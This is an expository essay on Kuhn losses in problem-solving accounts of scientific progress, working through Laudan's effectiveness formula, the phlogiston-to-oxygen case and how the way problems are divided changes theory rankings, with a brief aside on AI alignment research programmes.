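# Counting Kuhn losses in problem-solving accounts of scientific progress

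## Why progress is hard to judge when answers are lost

In the philosophy of science, a Kuhn loss is a success of an earlier theory that its successor does not retain. Scientists had an answer to some question about nature but lost it when they changed theories, often for good reasons. The term is named after Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist turned historian and philosopher, who argued that the great changes in science regularly involve such losses.

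Such losses complicate the view that science progresses by solving problems, because a theory can solve new problems while giving up old solutions. Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, believed that weighing the gains against the losses could show whether such a theory was progress overall. This is difficult to do for a real pair of theories.

For a long time this difficulty hardly came up, because people thought scientific knowledge only accumulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) traces this view to Francis Bacon and René Descartes in the seventeenth century, who held that the right methods would guarantee new truths. Auguste Comte built it into his positivism in the 1830s. As late as 1936, the historian George Sarton wrote that acquiring and ordering positive knowledge were the only "truly cumulative and progressive" human activities.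 On this view, scientists may have to correct an error now and then, but nobody has to ask which answers were lost when a new theory was adopted.

### Normal science and revolutions

Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that science moves through a cycle rather than steadily adding to a stock of knowledge. In his account, a mature science works under a paradigm, which is the set of shared theories, model solutions and standards that guide a scientific community. Much of that guidance comes from the model solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists some of Kuhn's own examples, including Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions and Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. Researchers study achievements like these and then work on new puzzles that resemble them.

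Kuhn called this everyday work normal science. As with a crossword, the solver expects that an answer exists and that finding it will depend mostly on skill. Progress is easy to see during such periods. Everyone agrees on what the puzzles are and what a solution looks like, so solutions accumulate much as Sarton imagined.

By a crisis, Kuhn meant a period when important puzzles have resisted solution for so long that researchers lose confidence in their paradigm. Even then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* points out, they do not drop the paradigm until they have another to replace it. A revolution is the replacement of one paradigm by a rival. Whether any historical episode strictly fits Kuhn's description is still controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, but Kuhn losses can occur either way, because they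 require only two successive theories and an answer that the first provides and the second lacks.

Since a paradigm includes standards as well as theories, a revolution can also change what counts as a problem. The community may hand some old problems to another science or declare them unscientific. "There are losses as well as gains in scientific revolutions," Kuhn wrote, adding that scientists tend to be peculiarly blind to the losses. He explained that the winning side trains the next generation from textbooks, while most of the losing side's books and articles go unread. For example, a chemist who has never read any phlogiston chemistry can't notice which of its answers have been lost.

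### What chemistry gave up with phlogiston

Phlogiston theory provides the standard example of a lost answer. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that bodies give off a substance, phlogiston, when they burn. They also used phlogiston to explain why metals resemble one another far more than their ores do. In their view, each metal consisted of its own particular earth combined with phlogiston, and this shared ingredient produced the metals' shared properties.

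Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry, which displaced phlogiston towards the end of the century, reversed this account. For Lavoisier, a burning body takes something in from the air, and the ore is the compound rather than the metal. His theory explained why the products of burning, added together, weigh more than the body that burned. But it did away with common "principles" such as phlogiston, and so lost the explanation of why metals are alike. Kuhn counted this as the loss of "an achieved solution" and also of a permissible question, because chemists working in Lavoisier's manner stopped asking it. For much of the nineteenth century, failing to explain the qualities of compounds did not count against a chemical theory. The loss lasted until the twentieth century, when the question came back together with some answers.

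There is reason to be cautious about dismissing phlogiston's explanation because phlogiston does not exist, since the same standard would dismiss a good part of Lavoisier's chemistry. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, points out that phlogiston had detailed links to things chemists observed and did in the laboratory, and that Lavoisier's own account of burning relied on caloric, a fluid of heat that was just as hypothetical. Lavoisier held that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas as the gas gives up its caloric. But gunpowder burns very well with no oxygen gas around it, as the chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet objected at the time.

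Writers differ in how broadly they use the term "Kuhn loss". The Kuhn scholar Paul Hoyningen-Huene, quoted on this point in Hartmann's *On correspondence* (2002), includes the lost ability to explain phenomena that people still accept as real, the disappearance of problems from the field, and the growing specialisation that makes it harder to talk to outsiders. Patton's *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* applies the term to the discarding of beliefs that used to be standard. That usage is too broad for counting solved problems, since a community can drop a false belief without losing any answers. The first item on Hoyningen-Huene's list, the loss of an explanation that people once had, is the one needed for such a count.

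The term "Kuhn loss" seems to go back to Heinz Post, a philosopher of science at Chelsea College in London. Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, refers to "what Post calls 'Kuhn-losses'", citing Post's 1971 paper "Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics". Post used the term to argue that, with one exception, such losses had not occurred.

### The requirement of full retention

Post was defending a demand, made by many philosophers, that a new theory keep all the successes of the old one and add some of its own. The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood stated this demand starkly in *The Idea of History*. He held that a later phase of thought makes progress on an earlier one if and only if it solves the problems that defeated the earlier phase without losing any of its solutions. If anything was lost, he thought, the loss could not be weighed against the gain.

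Karl Popper made much the same demand in 1975, but in terms of testing. He argued that a new theory, however revolutionary, must fully explain the old theory's success and do at least as well wherever the old one did well. According to the philosophy website Rational Realm, Imre Lakatos, who compared whole research programmes, required a successor to explain its rival's previous successes and to add new content that experiments bear out.

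Requiring a new theory to solve every problem its predecessor solved, and more, is appealing because nobody then needs to decide which problems are important or how many small ones make up for a large one. Laudan rejected this requirement, but he never denied that a theory which meets it has made progress.

A new theory fails the test of full retention if it loses even one answer. Let O be the set of problems that the old theory solves, and N the set that the new theory solves. Full retention means that N contains all of O and at least one other problem. If a single problem belongs to O but not to N, the new theory fails, however many new problems it solves. Returning to the old theory would not count as progress either, because O lacks the new theory's gains. The requirement therefore leaves the two theories unranked, even when the comparison looks lopsided.

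By itself, the loss of an answer shows only that the requirement to keep every answer is strict. It refutes the requirement only if the change was still progress, as most people would readily say of Lavoisier's chemistry. If chemistry lost an answer and still progressed, then progress cannot require keeping every answer. Anyone who defends the requirement has to deny either the loss or the progress.

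### Denying the loss, denying the progress, or weighing

Post's General Correspondence Principle requires a new theory to turn into the old one under the conditions in which tests had confirmed the old one well. Special relativity is the typical case. At speeds far below that of light, it gives practically the same results as Newton's mechanics, which is why engineers can still use Newton. Hartmann's reconstruction makes the claim quite exact. If A is the well-confirmed part of the old theory and B is the well-confirmed part of the new one, "zero Kuhn-losses" means that B contains all of A.

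Post thought that three centuries of physics and chemistry supported this. One of his favourite examples was the periodic table, whose pattern survived when quantum mechanics replaced the physics underneath it. The only exception he admitted was quantum mechanics, which does not strictly reduce to classical mechanics. He concluded that quantum mechanics must be incomplete and that theories that break the principle should be discarded. That gives up a lot to protect a historical generalisation, since quantum mechanics is, as Hartmann remarks, the best theory we have.

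Even Saunders, who defends a version of Post's principle for the mathematical theories of motion and fields, grants that one can always find some theorem or explanation with no precise counterpart in the successor theory. He complains that Laudan's counterexamples are short on detail, and he asks which of these losses are significant, a fair question that already accepts that losses occur.

The disagreement may come partly from the choice of examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn later held that a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some power to explain qualities. Relativity is a quantitative case, while explaining why metals resemble one another is a qualitative one. Kuhn and Post could both be largely right about their own examples. But the requirement of full retention covers both kinds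 of problem, so a single qualitative loss violates it.

The other premise was that science had progressed. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, used the name "Feyerabend gambit" for the conclusion that real science is neither progressive nor rational because it does not meet the traditional conditions for being either. The name refers to Paul Feyerabend, who developed the idea of incommensurability (the lack of a common measure between paradigms) at the same time as Kuhn. It may be unfair to him, since he also stressed, as Laudan did, that significant innovation is possible only because scientists accept losses. Taken at face value, the gambit has the strange implication that the whole of chemistry since phlogiston is not an advance, because it lost an answer about metals.

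Kuhn did not accept that result, although people often read him as if he had. He thought that scientists will not embrace a new paradigm unless it seems to resolve an outstanding problem that nothing else can, and promises to preserve a relatively large part of their existing problem-solving ability. So the number and precision of solved problems tend to grow through revolutions, even though some solutions are lost. But he would not turn this into a rule for choosing between paradigms. He wrote that counting the problems each side had solved might settle the matter if both sides shared one set of problems and one set of standards for solving them, which they never fully do.

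Laudan was more hopeful. He had criticised the requirement in *Two Dogmas of Methodology* (1976), and in 1981 he argued that philosophers had mistaken a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Keeping every earlier success and adding to them is one way to make progress, but they had assumed it was the only way. He thought historical scholarship had reliably established that successor theories do not always keep everything. He therefore required only that a later theory explain a larger number of important problems than its predecessor, even if it does not solve all the problems its predecessor solved. He developed this into a measure of problem-solving effectiveness, which also counts a theory's failures and confusions against it.

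Of the three responses, only this one keeps both premises. It also takes on the task that Collingwood had called impossible. Laudan admitted that he had not finished it, because he still needed unambiguous criteria for telling one problem from another and for weighting their importance. The chemistry of the 1780s shows why these criteria matter. Henry Cavendish, who knew Lavoisier's theory well, stayed with phlogiston in 1784 on the ground that it explained all the phenomena at least as well. Chang finds it hard to say which theory fitted the evidence worse, since there was no agreed way to combine such varied successes and failures into one figure. The winners may also not notice what has been lost. Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, observes that the oxygen chemists had little interest in the essence of metals, so on Laudan's account they felt no loss when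 they gave up phlogiston.

The same choice arises in a current dispute in AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed reasoning systems are and how to make their goals safe. Empirical alignment research is experimental research on making trained AI models, now mostly language models, behave as intended. Some people claim that the empirical work has outperformed agent foundations. Under full retention, a single question that agent foundations researchers have answered and experimenters have not would make the claim false, however much the experimenters had achieved. Someone who disregards losses could establish the claim just by listing experimental results. If gains and losses both count, whether the claim is true depends on which problems go on the list and how much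 each of them matters.

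## Laudan's formula and what it counts

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan explained how to weigh gains against losses. He ranked theories by the problems they solve, whether or not the theories are true. In his 1981 reply to critics, he gave a practical reason for leaving truth out. He thought it irrational to adopt a goal if we do not know how to achieve it, could not recognise that we had achieved it, and could not even tell whether we were getting closer to it. True theories seemed to him to be such a goal, whereas scientists can say which problems they have solved.

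### Empirical and conceptual problems

An empirical problem is a supposed fact about the world that a community thinks needs explaining. A standard example is the regularity with which heavy bodies fall towards the earth. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, points out that the fact need not be real, as long as scientists believe it is. They must also want an explanation. No theory explains the number of pebbles on a given beach, but that number is not an empirical problem because nobody wants it explained.

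If a theory explains the supposed fact, it has solved the problem. If it does not but a rival does, the problem is an anomaly for that theory. If no theory explains the fact, the problem is unsolved. For example, Descartes's astronomy explained why all the planets travel round the sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Newton's mechanics did not, so the problem was an anomaly for the Newtonians. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, was an unsolved problem for much of the nineteenth century.

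An anomaly is usually an observation that contradicts a theory, but Laudan also uses the word for observations that a theory is consistent with but doesn't explain. Newton's laws, for example, are consistent with the planets all going round the same way, but don't explain why they do. Caamaño-Alegre, in *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies*, discusses several more of Laudan's examples, including the neat fit between the coastlines of continents, which theories of a stable earth didn't explain. *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"* (1980) disputes that Laudan had discovered a new class of anomalies, since more traditional views could accommodate them. That may be so, but it doesn't affect the count, which requires only that failing to explain something can be held against a theory.

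Counting a theory's silence on a problem against it matters a good deal for Kuhn losses. A theory that drops an old answer does not thereby make a false prediction, so testing only its predictions would not reveal the loss. Laudan (1997), in *How About Bust?*, attributed the broader demand that a theory account for the main known phenomena in its field to the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem. Laudan contrasted this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that it is enough for everything a theory implies about observable things to be true. A theory could meet van Fraassen's condition while leaving many of the problems in its field unsolved.

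A conceptual problem is a fault in a theory rather than a puzzling fact about nature. It is internal if the theory's own ideas are vague, circular or inconsistent. Shan's example in *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress*, the question of what absolute space is, seems to be internal, because absolute space was part of Newton's own theory and its meaning was unclear. A conceptual problem is external if the theory clashes with another doctrine that people have good reason to believe. In Galileo's time, for example, the new astronomy set the earth in motion, which conflicted with the accepted physics. According to Moser, Laudan counted not only contradictions but also cases in which one theory makes another implausible, or is merely compatible with a theory it ought to support.

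The other doctrine need not be scientific either. Laudan included metaphysics, methodology and even ideology, if well founded. Koertge objected that much of what people call metaphysical criticism is really logical or empirical criticism. If she is right about a particular case, whoever does the count must avoid counting one fault under two headings.

### Why Laudan compared research traditions

People use "theory" both for specific claims, such as Einstein's account of the photoelectric effect, and for large families of claims, such as the theory of evolution. Laudan called such a family a research tradition. Its members share assumptions about what exists and how to study it.

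Gholson and Barker, in *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan*, apply the idea to the psychology of learning. By about 1930 the field had two well-established camps. Conditioning theorists held that animals learn by linking particular stimuli to responses, while cognitive theorists held that they learn by testing hypotheses. For example, a rat in a simple learning task may keep choosing the same side for a while before it finds the right answer. Cognitive theorists said the rat was trying out a guess, and conditioning theorists said its behavior was a by-product of earlier rewards. Conditioning theory was much more successful for the next two decades, but around 1960 several of its leading figures switched to the cognitive view.

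Hardly any specific theory lasted through that whole period. Koertge explains that this is why Laudan usually compared traditions, which outlast their theories and supply them with problems and ways of solving them. But a tradition makes no testable predictions by itself, so its score has to come from its theories. Laudan judged a tradition's adequacy at a given time by how well its latest theories solved problems, and treated its rate of improvement separately.

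It can be hard to say what belongs to a tradition. Shan (2022) observes in *The Functional Approach* that evolution by natural selection seems naturally central to Darwinism, but that it is extremely difficult to state a version all Darwinians shared. Laudan answered that a tradition can change any of its principles over time. Gholson and Barker note that Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Newton may have had no single principle in common, although each shared some with others in the group. Laudan's view fits the history better than a fixed core would, but it leaves a tradition's boundaries loose, and those boundaries determine which solutions count as its own.

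### The rule as a formula

Laudan stated his measure in words. Moser summarises it as the number and importance of the empirical problems that a theory solves, minus the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual problems that it faces. One can reconstruct this rule in symbols. For a theory T,

E(T) = W(solved) − W(anomalies) − W(conceptual)

Here E(T) is the theory's problem-solving effectiveness, and each W is the total weight of the problems under that heading. A problem's weight is a number representing its importance, and there is no obvious way to set it. If every problem has a weight of 1, each W is just a count. The second theory is progress over the first if its E is higher.

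The totals make sense only if the lists are finite. Koertge doubted that they were, because a theory has infinitely many consequences and so seems to solve infinitely many problems. Laudan replied that a theory gets credit only for states of affairs that people have already observed, and nobody can have observed infinitely many. This reply leaves open how to divide the observations into separate problems.

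Shan illustrates the rule with two rival theories. One has 50 solved problems and a total of 10 anomalies and conceptual problems, while the other has 10 solved problems and a total of 50 anomalies and conceptual problems. With equal weights, they score 40 and −40. This comparison doesn't need a formula, because the first theory is ahead on both counts. The subtraction becomes useful when each theory has solved a problem that the other has not.

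### What happens to a lost problem

The formula has no term for Kuhn losses and does not need one, because it already counts them as long as the lost problem stays in the comparison. For example, phlogiston theory explained why metals are alike, but Lavoisier's chemistry did not. The problem is therefore not among those his chemistry solved, and it also counts as an anomaly for his chemistry because a rival had solved it. Caamaño-Alegre notes that Laudan classed Kuhn losses of this sort as anomalies that do not refute the theory.

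Suppose an old theory solves ten problems. A new theory solves eight of them, losing two, and also solves five that the old theory does not. All the problems have equal weight, and neither theory has conceptual problems. The scores are as follows:

| Problems | Number | Old theory | New theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 8 | +8 | +8 |
| Lost | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Gained | 5 | −5 | +5 |
| Effectiveness | | 5 | 11 |

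The new theory solves 13 problems and has 2 anomalies, so it scores 13 − 2 = 11. The old theory solves 10 and has 5 anomalies, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5. The new theory is therefore ahead by 6 on Laudan's measure, whereas the two losses would have left the theories unranked under the requirement of full retention.

The new theory's 2 anomalies are the two lost problems, so taking off another 2 points to account for Kuhn losses, which would lower its score to 9, would wrongly count them twice. The new theory would still win in this example, but in a closer contest the extra subtraction can reverse the result. If the new theory had kept seven of the ten problems, lost three and gained four, it would score 11 − 3 = 8 and the old theory 10 − 4 = 6. Subtracting the three losses again would lower the new theory's score to 5, below the old theory's.

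### Why retained problems cancel out

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let R be the number of problems retained, L the number lost and G the number gained. The new theory solves R + G problems and has L anomalies, while the old theory solves R + L and has G anomalies. With equal weights and no conceptual problems,

E(new) = R + G − L

E(old) = R + L − G

E(new) − E(old) = 2(G − L)

The gap between the scores is 2 × (gains − losses), which in the example is 2(5 − 2) = 6. R has dropped out, so nobody has to list all the problems that both theories solve in order to calculate the gap. But each score still includes R, so the ratio between them has little significance. With eight shared problems the scores are 11 and 5, and the new theory seems more than twice as good, but with eight hundred they are 803 and 797.

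The factor of two arises because each problem that only one theory solves counts for that theory and against the other. It doubles the margin but cannot change which theory is ahead. For two theories without conceptual problems, and with equal weights, one could therefore ignore the anomalies and ask only which theory solves more problems. Laudan put his rule that way in 1981, when he wrote "prefer theories which solve the larger number of problems."

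A third theory does not change this result. Suppose another rival solves four problems that neither the old nor the new theory can solve. Those four become anomalies for both, so the scores fall from 11 and 5 to 7 and 1, but the gap is still 6.

The result also holds when problems have unequal weights, provided that both theories get the same credit for a retained problem. The new theory's lead is then twice the difference between the total weight of the gains and that of the losses. Laudan allowed an anomaly's weight to depend on such things as its age, so a problem might have weight w when a theory solves it and weight v when a theory fails to. Each gain then adds w + v to the new theory's lead, and each loss subtracts w + v.

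Conceptual problems do not count twice in this way, because a fault in one theory does not raise its rival's score. If the new theory has K more conceptual problems than the old one, its lead is 2(G − L) − K. In the example, the new theory could have five more conceptual problems than the old one and still be ahead by one point. Koertge reports that Laudan thought conceptual problems at least as important as empirical ones in the history of science. But if every problem has a weight of 1, an empirical problem that only one theory solves changes the gap by 2, and a conceptual problem changes it by 1. Conceptual problems would need twice the weight to matter equally.

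*Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993) presents a historical case that seems to go against the formula. Between 1840 and 1885, chemists preferred Justus von Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Lavoisier's, which had one. Lavoisier's theory held that all acids contain oxygen, so it could not explain why compounds without oxygen, such as hydrogen chloride, are acids. Lavoisier's theory leads by two on conceptual problems alone, but Liebig's would still come out ahead if it had solved at least two more empirical problems than Lavoisier's, so the case counts against the formula only if it had not.

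Lavoisier's one problem may also not have been conceptual. The acidity of hydrogen chloride looks like a fact about the world, and Liebig, who defined acids as compounds containing hydrogen that a metal can replace, could explain it. If the problem is relabelled as empirical, Lavoisier's theory still loses a point but Liebig's gains one, so the gap shrinks from two to one.

### Problems that no theory has solved

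The formula does not count problems that no theory has solved. They are not anomalies, because a problem is an anomaly for a theory only if a rival has solved it. Adding a hundred such problems to the example would leave the scores at 11 and 5.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave thought this could not be right, and Caamaño-Alegre agrees with him. Musgrave's counterexample was the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since the mid-nineteenth century that Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's mechanics predicts, but nobody had a satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity in 1915. By Laudan's rule, the orbit was not an anomaly for Newton's mechanics until then, so the Newtonian score would have dropped in 1915 even though neither Newton's theory nor the planet had changed.

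Laudan waited until a problem had been solved before counting it against a theory, because until then it may be unclear which theory ought to solve it. Biologists, chemists and physicists all looked for the cause of Brownian motion, so it would have been premature to hold it against any one of their theories. Caamaño-Alegre replies that such uncertainty is not the general case. She would count a striking phenomenon against a theory if it closely resembles the theory's standard applications or has a close causal connection with them. The fact that the planets all orbit in the same direction qualifies, since Newton's mechanics already dealt with the paths of comets and planets.

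The dispute often doesn't affect how two theories rank. If an unsolved problem falls within the field of both theories, counting it against both lowers each score by the same amount and does not change the gap between them. The dispute matters when the problem falls within the field of only one theory, or when someone wants to assess a theory by itself.

Laudan's later remarks are hard to reconcile with the 1977 rule. In 1997 he described Duhem's demand as applying to the known facts in a theory's field, without adding that a rival must have explained them. He also criticised Bayesians, who assess theories by how probable they are given the evidence, for letting scientists set aside a failed prediction if they were already confident of the theory. He called it bad scientific practice to leave such a failure unexplained. But under the 1977 rule, a failure that no rival can explain does not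 count against the theory, although solving it would count in the theory's favour.

### Laudan's admission that the model was a sketch

A theory can also raise its score through makeshift assumptions. Suppose the new theory's supporters add two, each of which does nothing except account for one of the lost problems. The theory now solves 15 problems and has no anomalies, so its score rises from 11 to 15. Moser objects that Laudan's account makes such additions rational. They could lower the score only under the conceptual heading, by making the theory vague or putting it in conflict with something else.

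By 1997 Laudan wanted more than his formula required. He discussed how astronomers in the 1840s dealt with Uranus, which was straying from its predicted path. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unseen planet could be responsible, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune. Laudan concluded that scientists may excuse a favoured theory only after they have found a new assumption that explains the failure and that they can test independently. This condition is sensible, but it adds to the formula, which gives a solution the same credit with or without independent support.

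Others have objected that the measure leaves out truth. Shan recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Alexander Bird in which scientists replace a false theory with a true one that, at first, solves fewer problems. If the false theory solves ten problems and the true one solves only six of those, the scores are 10 and 2, so the change counts as a step backwards. Laudan's reply to a similar complaint about Copernicus suggests that he would have accepted this result. He argued that a theory's later success does not show that it was reasonable to accept it from the start, because people can judge only by the evidence and arguments they have at the time. We know which theory in Bird's example is true, but the scientists in it do not.

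In 1981 Laudan called his account "a sketch of a model of scientific growth rather than a fully-developed model." He wanted criteria for separating and weighting problems, an account of how problems arise, and a method of searching for solutions. The model covered only cases in which a solution follows deductively from a theory and the starting conditions. Many scientific theories give only probabilities. A theory that gives a patient a 70 per cent chance of recovering does not entail that the patient will recover, and Laudan had no statistical version of the model for deciding whether such a theory has solved the problem.

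## Listing the problems and deciding which are solved

In the running example, the new theory leads by 11 to 5 only because someone has already divided the two theories' successes into separate problems and decided which theory solves each one. Laudan never settled how to separate problems. He did have a test for whether a theory solves a problem, but two critics at a 1978 symposium thought almost anything could pass it.

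### Is the orbit of Mars one problem or many?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on scientific progress, Ilkka Niiniluoto gives the example of using Newton's mechanics to work out the orbit of Mars. This could count as solving one problem or infinitely many. Once we know where Mars starts, the theory gives its position at every later moment, and each of those positions could be treated as the answer to a separate problem.

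Neither description is wrong, but the second makes scores useless. If predicting one planet's path gives a theory an infinite score, solving more problems can't raise that score, and any rival that also predicts a planet's path will tie with it.

Popper had already faced a version of this difficulty. He wanted each new theory to have more content than the one it replaced, meaning roughly that it should imply more about the world. In 1976 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum published three articles arguing that Popper had found no workable way to compare the content of theories. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, reviews the argument, which rules out two obvious methods of comparison.

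Comparing theories by counting everything that follows logically from each one always gives a tie, because every theory has infinitely many consequences and these infinities are all the same size. For example, if Mars has two moons, it follows that Mars has at least one moon, that Mars has two moons or snow is green, and so on without end.

The other method is to check whether one theory's consequences include all of the other's. If everything that follows from Newton's theory (N) also followed from Einstein's (E), then N itself would follow from E, because N follows from itself. But the two theories contradict each other, so E also implies that N is false. E would then be inconsistent. So if Einstein's theory is consistent, it does not include all the consequences of Newton's. By the same reasoning, Newton's theory, if consistent, does not include all the consequences of Einstein's.

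Before Neptune was discovered, astronomers combined Newton's laws with the assumption that there were seven planets. Adams and Le Verrier kept the laws but assumed an eighth planet. The two assumptions contradict each other, so neither system includes all the consequences of the other, even though the correction was small and looks like a clear gain.

Replacing consequences with questions doesn't help. Popper suggested turning each consequence into a question, such as "Is it the case that Mars has two moons?" This gives exactly one question per consequence, so the comparison fails for the same reasons as before. He also suggested comparing the questions each theory can answer, whatever the answers are. This is more promising, because theories that contradict each other can still answer the same question. Grünbaum argued that it fails too. One difficulty he raised, which Koertge mentions,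 is that a theory may reject a question instead of answering it.

Worrall accepts all this but thinks the idea of increasing content can be partly rescued. Galileo held that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate. According to Newton, the acceleration increases slightly as the body gets closer to the centre of the earth, so Galileo's law does not follow from Newton's theory, but a very similar law does. For a body dropped from the Tower of Pisa, which is about 56 metres high, the acceleration changes by only about two parts in 100,000 on the way down. Galileo could not have detected that. Newton's theory therefore includes a replacement for Galileo's law that fits the observations just as well, while nothing like Newton's whole theory follows from Galileo's.

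This is a good reason to say that Newton's theory retained Galileo's solution, even though the two theories are strictly inconsistent. But it does not help with Kuhn losses. Lavoisier's chemistry had no near-equivalent of the phlogiston explanation of why metals are alike, so Worrall's method cannot show that Lavoisier's chemistry had more content than phlogiston theory. Showing that still requires counting the problems each theory solved.

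### What happens when the gains are merged

Laudan avoided Grünbaum's difficulty by counting only what people had already observed, which is always finite. But a finite count can still depend on how we divide the problems. Suppose astronomers have recorded the position of Mars on 1,000 nights, and Newton's theory accounts for every record. We could say it has solved 1,000 problems, one problem, or perhaps twenty if we group the records by year. If we treat each night as a separate problem, an astronomer can raise the theory's score just by observing Mars on the next clear night.

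How finely we divide problems often makes no difference to a comparison between theories. If a rival theory also accounts for all 1,000 records, they count as retained and cancel out, whether we treat them as one problem or 1,000. The division matters only for gains and losses, which are the problems that just one of the theories solves.

The way problems are listed can change which theory scores higher. Suppose the five gains in the running example are the facts that phosphorus, sulphur, tin, lead and mercury each weigh more after combining with something from the air. One chemist might list these as five problems, since each took its own experiment to establish. Another might list a single problem, why substances gain weight when they burn or when a metal turns to a powdery ash. If we use the second chemist's list and change nothing else, the new theory solves 8 + 1 = 9 problems and has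 2 anomalies, so it scores 7, down from 11 on the first chemist's list. The old theory solves 10 and has 1 anomaly, so it scores 9 on either list.

| Separate problems among the gains | Old theory | New theory | New theory's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 11 | +6 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The new theory's lead has fallen from +6 to −2, although nobody has made a new observation or changed either theory. Each merger that removes one gain lowers the lead by two.

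We can count the losses just as flexibly. If we also merge the two losses into one, each theory solves one problem that the other doesn't, and the scores are level. Someone who preferred the old theory could instead split the question of why metals are alike into three: why they all shine, why they all bend under the hammer and why they can all be melted and cast.

The rival theories of acids show that this happens with real theories as well as with invented numbers. *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* counts three conceptual problems for Liebig's theory and one for Lavoisier's, treating the acidity of all the halogen hydrides as a single problem. If we list four of these compounds separately (hydrogen fluoride, hydrogen chloride, hydrogen bromide and hydrogen iodide), Lavoisier's theory has four problems to Liebig's three, and the order is reversed.

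We can reasonably count the four cases as one problem because the same false assumption, that every acid contains oxygen, causes the trouble in all of them. But then we also have to ask whether Liebig's three problems have a common cause, since it would be unfair to group one theory's failures by cause and list the other's one by one.

### Possible remedies

Counting kinds of problem is one way to keep repeated observations from inflating a score. A thousand positions of Mars would then count once, and a theory would have to explain something else, such as the tides, to earn more credit. This approach has some support in scientific practice. In a later paper, *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, Laudan included among the familiar rules for judging theories that a good theory should explain different kinds of facts.

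But the kinds differ from one theory to another. Galileo's laws covered falling bodies and projectiles near the earth, while Kepler's covered the planets. Newton's theory treats all of these as examples of one kind, bodies moving under gravity. It therefore solved at least two problems if we count by the older kinds, but only one if we count by Newton's. It would be strange for a theory to lose credit for showing that two kinds of motion were really the same.

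We could avoid that by always using the kinds recognised before the new theory. But sometimes the new theory's achievement is to separate things that people used to lump together. Doctors once regarded fever as a single disease, while later doctors explained malaria, typhoid and influenza separately. Under the old classification, those separate explanations count as one solved problem.

Another remedy is to fix the list of problems before scoring. This is good practice because it stops people from merging their opponent's gains after seeing the totals. But it doesn't show which way of dividing up the problems is right, and two careful people could fix different lists.

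The date of the list also matters. Suppose someone draws up the list when only the old theory exists and includes only the ten problems it solves. The old theory then scores 10, while the new one solves 8, has 2 anomalies and scores 6. The new theory gets no credit for its gains, so the best it can do is tie, and only by solving all ten. A fair list must therefore include problems that nobody has solved yet. Even that may not be enough, because people don't always recognise in advance that something needs explaining. According to Koertge, most phlogiston chemists did not think the gain in weight during burning deserved an explanation. They would probably have left one of Lavoisier's main successes off their list.

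Laudan suggested that erotetic logic, the logic of questions, might help. It studies what makes something an answer to a question and how questions are related. One standard approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in connection with other theories of progress, treats a problem as a set of possible complete answers, exactly one of which is true. The set for the question of where Mars is tonight contains every position Mars could have, and the set for the question of its orbit contains every path it could follow.

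We can avoid some double counting by checking whether one question includes another. If we know the complete path of Mars, including when it reaches each point, then we also know where Mars is tonight. The question about the path therefore includes the question about tonight, so we should not give a theory credit for answering both.

Any two questions can be merged into one. "Does the earth move?" and "Is hydrogen chloride an acid?" are both yes-or-no questions, and together they make a single question with four complete answers, one for each combination of yes and no. The merged question is odd but logically permissible. If every completely answered question earns one point, answering both earns two points when they are counted separately but only one when they are merged.

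One possible fix is to give more credit for questions with more possible answers. A yes-or-no question might be worth one point, and a question with four possible answers two, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to narrow four possibilities down to one. Merging independent questions would then not change the total. But locating Mars along its path to the nearest hundredth of a degree means choosing among 36,000 possibilities, which would be worth about fifteen points, while finding out whether the earth moves would be worth one. That doesn't seem to match the importance of the two discoveries. And for many of the problems that interested Laudan, such as why metals are alike, nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

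Philosophers have not settled on a better account since then. Elliott (2019), in *Research Problems*, observes that the classical accounts deal with intellectual problems, often defined in relation to theories, and that no account yet covers practical or applied problems as well. He proposes a framework for both. Until there is an agreed way to divide problems, it seems best to repeat a count under several reasonable divisions and to trust the ranking only if it holds under all of them. In the running example, with two losses, the new theory stays ahead as long as its gains amount to at least three separate problems. Anyone who relies on its lead of six should be able to explain why at least three of the five are distinct.

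### Laudan's test for a solution

After listing the problems, someone has to decide which ones each theory solves. Laudan held that a theory solves an empirical problem if a description of the puzzling state of affairs follows logically from the theory and the initial conditions. In 1977 he allowed the description to be approximate. On his account, the theory doesn't have to be true or even have much evidence for it.

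Ptolemy's astronomy is one of Laudan's examples. Mars usually moves eastward against the stars, but from time to time it stops, moves westward for a while and then turns back. Ptolemy supposed that Mars travels around a small circle, an epicycle, while the centre of that circle travels around the earth on a larger one. If the two circles have suitable sizes and speeds, it follows that Mars will sometimes appear to move backwards. So on Laudan's test Ptolemy solved the problem of Mars's backward motion, even though Mars does not move around the earth.

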